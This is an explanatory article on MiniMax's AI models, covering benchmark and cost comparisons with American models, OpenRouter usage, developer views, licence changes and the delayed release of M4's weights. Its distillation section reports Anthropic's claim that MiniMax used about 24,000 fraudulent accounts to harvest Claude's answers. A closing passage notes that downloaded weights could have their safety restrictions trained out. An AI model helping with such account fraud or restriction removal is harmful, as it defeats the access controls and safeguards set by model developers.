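Yan's December 2025 estimate was about the best Chinese models, so MiniMax's own models are a slightly stricter test of it. The table compares each MiniMax model with a leading American model on the same version of the index.

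| Version | MiniMax model | American model | Share of score | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (late 2025) | M2: 61 | Top score: 73 | 84% | Not known |
| 4.0 (early 2026) | M2.5: 42 | GPT-5.2: 50 | 84% | About 1/19 |
| 4.1 (June 2026) | M3: 44 | Claude Opus 4.8: 56 | 79% | Not known |
| 5 (December 2026) | M4: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 72% | About 1/15 |

The 73 in the first row is the highest score on version 3.0. The leader in October, when M2 came out, cannot have scored more, so M2 had at least 84% of the leader's score then. In the second row, M2.5 is about a month newer than the comparison, which makes its share look higher. In June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 60 but was unavailable; M3's share of that score would be 73%. The last row mixes two minor revisions of version 5, but this probably matters little, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's score moved by only a point between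 the launch version and the current one.

None of the four results is close to 95%, and other Chinese companies weren't much closer when Yan spoke to Burns. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 both scored 42 on version 4.0, each 84% of GPT-5.2's score. The falling percentages in the table don't show that MiniMax is falling further behind, because the tests also became harder.

Yan's estimate is much closer to the results on tests that MiniMax chose itself. By the company's own measurements, which VentureBeat reported, M2 scored 69.4 on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, or 93% of GPT-5's 74.9. On τ²-Bench, which tests tool use in customer service, M2 scored 77.2, or 96% of GPT-5's 80.1. MiniMax trained M2 for coding and tool use, and Yan named both in his interview with the *Global Times*. His estimate seems fair for that kind of work in late 2025, but too generous for models in general.

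The claim about cost held up better at first. M2's price per token was a tenth of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5's for input and a twelfth for output. The saving over GPT-5 was smaller, since M2 cost about a quarter as much for input and an eighth as much for output. M2's long answers reduced that saving further. M2 used 120 million tokens on the Index, at least as many as any other model, so its output must have cost at least 12% as much as GPT-5's, and more if GPT-5 used fewer tokens. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis still listed the open-weight M2.7 among the 13 models offering the most intelligence for their price, 9 of which were open-weight.

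How M4 compares depends heavily on which American model one picks. M4 cost $1.74 per task and Claude Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, which puts M4 well below Yan's figure of one tenth, but Fable is the most expensive model in its class. Claude Opus 5.5 cost $10.04 per task at the launch of version 5, about six times as much as M4. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored higher than M4, with 55, and cost less, at $1.27 per task. As of October 2026, Sol, an American model, came closest to Yan's formula, with 95% of Opus 5.5's score at an eighth of its cost.

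M3's decline shows why a low token price is no longer enough. M3 still costs $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, the same as M2 a year earlier. But on version 5 of the Index it costs $1.29 per task, 2 cents more than Sol, and scores 19. These models process about a hundred times as many input tokens as they produce in output on the Index, so most of the cost can come from input stored through prefix caching, which providers sell at a discount. M4's 13.9 billion input tokens would have cost about $695 at its cached price of $0.05 per million if all of them had been cached, while its 143 million output tokens cost about $443. MiniMax has adapted by setting M4's ordinary input price at nearly three times M3's and its cached input price slightly lower than M3's.

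Among Chinese models, M4 is still a bargain. Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same score and costs $3.68 per task.

### What a ratio of scores can and can't show

Ratios between Index scores aren't meaningful, because a score of zero doesn't mean no ability. AA-Briefcase produces Elo ratings, like those used in chess, from comparisons between pairs of models. To turn a rating into a percentage, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1,812, the highest at the launch of version 5, becomes 66%. A model rated 1,000 gets 25%, which is 38% of Sonnet's score. If Artificial Analysis subtracted nothing, the same ratings would give 91% and 50%, and the ratio would be 55%. The factual questions have the opposite problem, since a model that answered none of them would still get the full 5 points for not hallucinating.

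Strict marking also magnifies small differences. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria for 100 tasks, or about 13 per task, and an answer earns credit only if it meets all the criteria for its task. Suppose one model meets each criterion 95% of the time and another 90% of the time, and the criteria are independent. The second model meets about 95% as many criteria as the first but completes only about half as many tasks (25% versus 51%). Someone who needs finished work would care about the difference in tasks completed, while someone who checks and corrects each answer might care more about the difference in criteria met.

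Other scoring methods avoid the problem of comparing index versions, but the ratios between their scores can still mislead. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one long-running scale, which fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The site Globaia switched its charts to this scale because version 5 of the Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models. It warns that only the difference between two scores is meaningful. Dividing them would give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 87% of GPT-5's ability, which would seem implausible to people who have used both. Artificial Analysis now also publishes a Progress Index, which estimates ability so that models released years apart can be compared.

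The Index shows that Yan's 95% figure holds only on favourable tests, though it cannot prove the figure wrong. The order of the models is firmer evidence than the percentages, and a group of closed American models has ranked above MiniMax's on every version of the Index.

### Training on Claude's outputs

A high score also does not show how a company achieved it. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of secretly training their models on answers from Claude. This is a form of distillation, in which a weaker model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller versions, but Anthropic forbids competitors from distilling Claude and does not sell access to it in China.

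Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them, about four-fifths, to MiniMax, compared with 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax's requests focused on agentic coding and tool use, the areas where its models score best. Anthropic said it identified MiniMax from request metadata and infrastructure, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. It also said that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

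The details are specific, and Anthropic could see the traffic. But it is a competitor, published no logs outsiders could check, and used the case to argue for chip export controls it already supported. Bloomberg reported the accusation the same day, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice ends.

If Anthropic is right, part of MiniMax's progress depended on the models of the companies it was trying to catch. That would help explain a short lag, since MiniMax could train on a new American model's outputs as soon as the model went on sale. It would also make overtaking those companies harder, because copying helps less once a company has caught up. Distillation affects Yan's "tenth of the cost" less directly, because it makes a model cheaper to develop but doesn't change the computation needed to run it.

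In July 2026, Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, which looked almost as good as the best American models. In *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called distillation an important problem but said such a narrow gap made it "much harder to argue" that Chinese companies kept up through distillation alone. He also credited Chinese talent and resources. He estimated that Chinese models offered something like 90% of the capabilities of American ones, a little below Yan's estimate, at a fraction of the cost.

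The gap no longer looks so narrow in version 5, which weakens the premise of this argument, but the amount of data still supports his conclusion. Even if each of the 13 million exchanges had contained 10,000 tokens, a high estimate, they would total 130 billion tokens, less than 2% of the 7.5 trillion on which MiniMax further trained Text-01 to make M1. Training on Claude's answers could have made a capable model better at working as an agent, since a small amount of well-chosen data helps a lot with that, but MiniMax had to build the capable model first.

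## How much developers used the models, and on what terms

Developers choose models for their price and convenience as well as the abilities that tests measure. The best public record of their choices comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models from many companies. MiniMax's M2.5 was the most used model there for part of February 2026. By mid-November, MiniMax had no model in the weekly top ten.

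### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* (2026) ranks models by the number of tokens they process, counting both input and output. The weekly ranking covers the last seven complete days, so it changes daily. A free version of a model has its own entry. OpenRouter warns that these totals do not measure quality, spending, or the number of users or requests.

The totals also leave out most of the market. Aubakirova and Midha (2025) of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in December that OpenRouter was processing more than 1 trillion tokens a day. OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' programs use its models, had averaged about 8.6 trillion a day in October. OpenRouter's totals also exclude most requests from developers with a Claude Code or Codex subscription, which usually go straight to Anthropic or OpenAI. This makes open-weight models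 look more popular than they are. But the totals also exclude anyone who downloads MiniMax's weights and runs them privately, which lowers MiniMax's total.

### From M2 to first place

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz, examined records of more than 100 trillion tokens, without access to the text. MiniMax's models processed 1.26 trillion tokens between November 2024 and November 2025, which placed it sixth among developers of open-weight models, far behind DeepSeek's 14.37 trillion. The study describes MiniMax as going "from zero to substantial traffic in a single quarter", so most of its tokens probably came from M2, which was on sale for only the last five weeks of the period. Chinese open-weight models together averaged 13% of OpenRouter's weekly tokens and came close to 30% in some weeks.

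In a single week, M2.5 processed nearly twice MiniMax's total for those 13 months. Using data from 24 February, Gülen (2026), in *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*, put its weekly total at 2.45 trillion tokens, ahead of Moonshot's second-placed Kimi K2.5 at 1.21 trillion. Four days later, the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported about 1.7 trillion for M2.5. Both figures can be right, because they cover different seven-day periods. Two copies of OpenRouter's ranking from that month list 2.83 trillion and 2.09 trillion for M2.5.

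The end of free access probably explains much of the fall. The coding tool Kilo Code offered M2.5 for free from 12 to 19 February, according to a launch-week post. A seven-day period ending on 23 February would include three days of that offer, while one ending on 27 February would include none. Cline, another coding tool, ran a similar promotion, which may have ended on a different date. Gülen also reported that M2.5's use had risen 197% in a week, but the model had only just come out, so the earlier week's data probably covered fewer than seven days.

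The 61% in Gülen's headline is the Chinese share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most used models, or 5.3 trillion of 8.7 trillion. OpenRouter handled about 12.1 trillion tokens in total, so the Chinese models in the top ten had about 44% of its traffic, and M2.5 alone had about 20%. Less used Chinese models would add to the 44%. CGTN wrongly described the figures as "global token usage". They cover only OpenRouter, and OpenAI's API had handled about 12.1 trillion tokens in roughly a day and a half the previous October.

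At least some of this was real demand from abroad. Chris Clark, OpenRouter's chief operating officer, said Chinese open-weight models were "disproportionately heavy in agentic flows run by U.S. firms". In agentic flows, a model carries out many steps by itself. M2.5's low price was a strong incentive. It cost $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.10 per million output tokens, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $5 and $25.

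### How quickly first place changed hands

By late April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 ranked first on OpenRouter, with 1.88 trillion tokens in a week. The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz described how the lead among open models passed from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi before new models from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek changed the ranking again.

| Week to | MiniMax's highest-placed model | Tokens | First place | Tokens |
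|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | M2.5, 1st | 2.45 trillion | M2.5 | 2.45 trillion |
| 15 September | None in top ten | Under 2.43 trillion | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | 17.4 trillion |
| Late October | M3.1 Flash (free), 4th | 12.6 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35.4 trillion |
| Mid-November | None in top ten | Under 3.89 trillion | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 58 trillion |

OpenRouter grew so fast that the total that put M2.5 first in February would have been only just enough for tenth place in September.

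MiniMax's return in October depended on a free model. The free version of M3.1 Flash averaged 1.8 trillion tokens a day over the week in the table. By the last day of that week, it had dropped out of OpenRouter's daily top ten, so it was processing less than 625 billion tokens, while the paid version had doubled to 678 billion. The free offer had probably ended or shrunk. On one day in mid-November, OpenRouter ranked the paid version eighth, with 535 billion tokens. Developers kept using M3.1 Flash once they had to pay, but at about a third of the free volume. At that daily rate, the paid version would process about 3.7 trillion tokens a week, well above M2.5's total in February.

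Aubakirova and Midha argued that when a new capability changes what users can do, they switch models and don't switch back. MiniMax's users instead came and left quickly, which fits better with another finding of the full study, that switching between open models is easy and users are eager to experiment. Developers seem to have used M2.5 because it was good and cheap, then moved on when another good, cheap model came out.

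### Free tokens and long sessions

OpenCode, a coding agent that can use many companies' models, publishes both token counts and spending. Over two months in 2026, M2.5 processed 15 trillion tokens in OpenCode, or 13% of the total, and ranked third. OpenCode's page for M2.5 records about $12,000 in spending, or 0.08 cents per million tokens, compared with a list price of 30 cents per million input tokens.

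Prefix caching cannot explain such a low price, although it covered 90% of the input. If nearly all of the 15 trillion tokens were input, as is usual for coding agents, the uncached tenth alone would have cost about $450,000 at list price. OpenCode's users must have got almost all of their M2.5 tokens free, unless they paid through a subscription that the spending figure leaves out.

These users ran 7.7 million sessions, averaging 1.9 million tokens each. A session can reach that size with far less new text, because a coding agent resends the history with every step. If it takes 40 steps and each adds 2,500 tokens, the last request contains 100,000 tokens, about as much as a novel, but the 40 requests together contain about 2 million. M2's long answers, which stood out in Artificial Analysis's tests, also raise the total, both when the model writes them and each time the agent resends them.

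MiniMax received 2.0% of the requests on OpenRouter in the week beginning 19 October. In a week close to that one, the free M3.1 Flash accounted for about 10% of the tokens processed by the top ten models, so MiniMax's requests were probably longer than average.

Spending would be a better guide to what developers value, but OpenRouter doesn't publish total spending on each company's models. In *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026), the research firm Sacra estimated that Chinese open models made up more than half of OpenRouter's use by July 2026, while OpenRouter's revenue per token had fallen by about 60%. The Chinese models' share of spending must have been well below their share of tokens.

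The OpenRouter and OpenCode figures are still good evidence that many developers tried MiniMax's models and found them useful enough for long tasks, but not that developers would prefer them to Claude or GPT at equal prices.

### What developers said after using them

Two days after M2 came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *MiniMax M2 & Agent*, called it "a very promising model". He gave it his usual test, writing code to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. M2 produced a good bicycle, partly hidden by a pelican with three beaks. The answer took 4,017 tokens and would have cost less than half a cent if MiniMax had not been offering M2 free until 7 November.

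Willison's practical observations are more useful than one drawing, which can't show whether a model is good at long coding jobs. M2's weights were small enough for a Mac Studio desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, and other developers were already running it on one. MiniMax had made its API compatible with Anthropic's, so Willison needed fewer than 30 lines of code to add M2 to his software. This compatibility made it equally easy to try M2 in place of Claude and to switch back.

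The AI newsletter The Batch based its article, *Open-Weights Coding Leader*, on published scores, not its own trials. It called M2 "notably verbose" but thought such cheap models would help small teams, because building a reliable agent takes many experiments and therefore many tokens. It also liked that M2, unlike OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, shows its reasoning in full rather than hiding or summarising it, because this makes an agent's decisions easier to check.

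A Hacker News user called viraptor, who had tried M2.1, gave a more detailed verdict in a December 2025 thread on the model. Viraptor placed it "somewhere around sonnet 4.5 level, probably below", and found that it followed instructions less well than Claude and could get lost. For difficult debugging or a large plan, viraptor would use something better, then give M2.1 the routine work that followed. M2.1 was cheap enough to run three copies on the same job and keep the one that succeeded.

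If M2.1 cost the same as M2, running three copies would cost less than a third as much as one run of Claude Sonnet 4.5, assuming similar numbers of tokens. But running several copies helps only if they make different mistakes and the developer can quickly tell which one is right. Automatic tests can show this for a small bug fix, but they help much less with a plan, which is where viraptor wanted a stronger model.

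In a Hugging Face thread about M2.7, one person who runs models on their own machines wrote that many owners of 200 to 400 gigabytes of graphics memory "love minimax because it is one of the best options at this size". The same person was considering other models because of M2.7's licence.

### From the MIT licence to a commercial ban

MiniMax released M1 under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to systems-analysis.ru, and M2 under the MIT licence. Both are standard open-source licences that allow commercial use. The European Open Source AI Index lists M2.5 under a modified MIT licence.

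MiniMax was much more restrictive with M2.7. It launched the model on 18 March 2026 without its weights, and ciw.news' *MiniMax closes its weights as China’s open-source era fades* (2026) described it as MiniMax's first proprietary model. MiniMax published the weights within weeks, but banned commercial use without its written permission. Anyone who got permission also had to display the words "Built with MiniMax M2.7".

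MiniMax at first called this a modified MIT licence, which made many developers angrier. In the Hugging Face thread *"Open source" my ass*, one user called the terms "source available with a leash". On Nvidia's developer forum, a user in a thread about running M2.5 warned that MiniMax had replaced a proper licence with this one just before release.

Developers wanted to know whether they could use M2.7 to write software that they would later sell. The licence bans any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage" and extends the ban to products that rely on the model, but it doesn't specify whether the ban covers code the model writes. One critic argued that even a hobbyist's patch to Linux, if written with M2.7, would be illegal once companies used it. That seems too strong, because the hobbyist's purpose was not commercial. Companies that used M2.7 to write paid software had more reason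 to worry.

Ryan Lee, MiniMax's head of developer relations, replied in the Hugging Face thread. He admitted that "modified MIT" had been a poor description and said the company was trying to balance openness with a sustainable business. He also complained that some hosting companies sold badly compressed or altered versions of MiniMax's models, so customers blamed MiniMax for the poor results. Critics answered that MiniMax could stop this by using trademark law to control the use of its name. This is a good objection, because the licence also restricted companies that ran the model properly for their own use.

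Lee said that some people at MiniMax had not wanted to release the weights at all, and that this licence was the best he could get. He warned that a backlash would make it harder to get agreement for the next release. So when Yan later promised to release models openly until AGI, his company had recently been divided over doing so.

MiniMax relaxed the terms for M3. Under M3's licence, a business may use the model commercially if it displays "Built with MiniMax M3" and notifies MiniMax. It needs permission only if the products using M3 bring in more than $20 million a year, so the large hosting companies that could compete with MiniMax's own service have to ask. The licence also bans military use. Developers thanked Lee and said MiniMax had listened, though one pointed out that the company had kept the unclear definition of commercial use.

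### Why M4's weights are late

The day after M4 launched, the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR found that the model's public repository held a technical report and a notice that the weights were coming, but no licence. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reported that MiniMax would release the weights after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hoped to finish within weeks. According to the software directory TrustList, the company has also reduced some of the public version's cybersecurity abilities and plans a separate edition for approved security researchers.

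A more specific reason emerged on 7 December. MiniMax's head of AI safety said that an M4 model had broken several encryption algorithms submitted to NIST, the American standards agency, according to a South China Morning Post report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). Researchers submit algorithms to NIST partly so that others can try to break them, and many never become standards, so the result doesn't mean that M4 can break the encryption that banks or messaging apps use. How serious the result is depends on which algorithms M4 broke.

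If M4 does have such abilities, MiniMax has good reason to test it before releasing the weights. The company can block dangerous requests on its own service, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and others could train the restrictions out of them. The delay also benefits MiniMax commercially, because nobody else can host M4 in the meantime. Customers had to wait for the weights of M2.7 and M3 as well, so a gap of a few weeks would be normal for the company, but the safety condition is new. In the same week, DeepSeek also announced conditions for releasing the weights of its own most capable model, TechNode reported.
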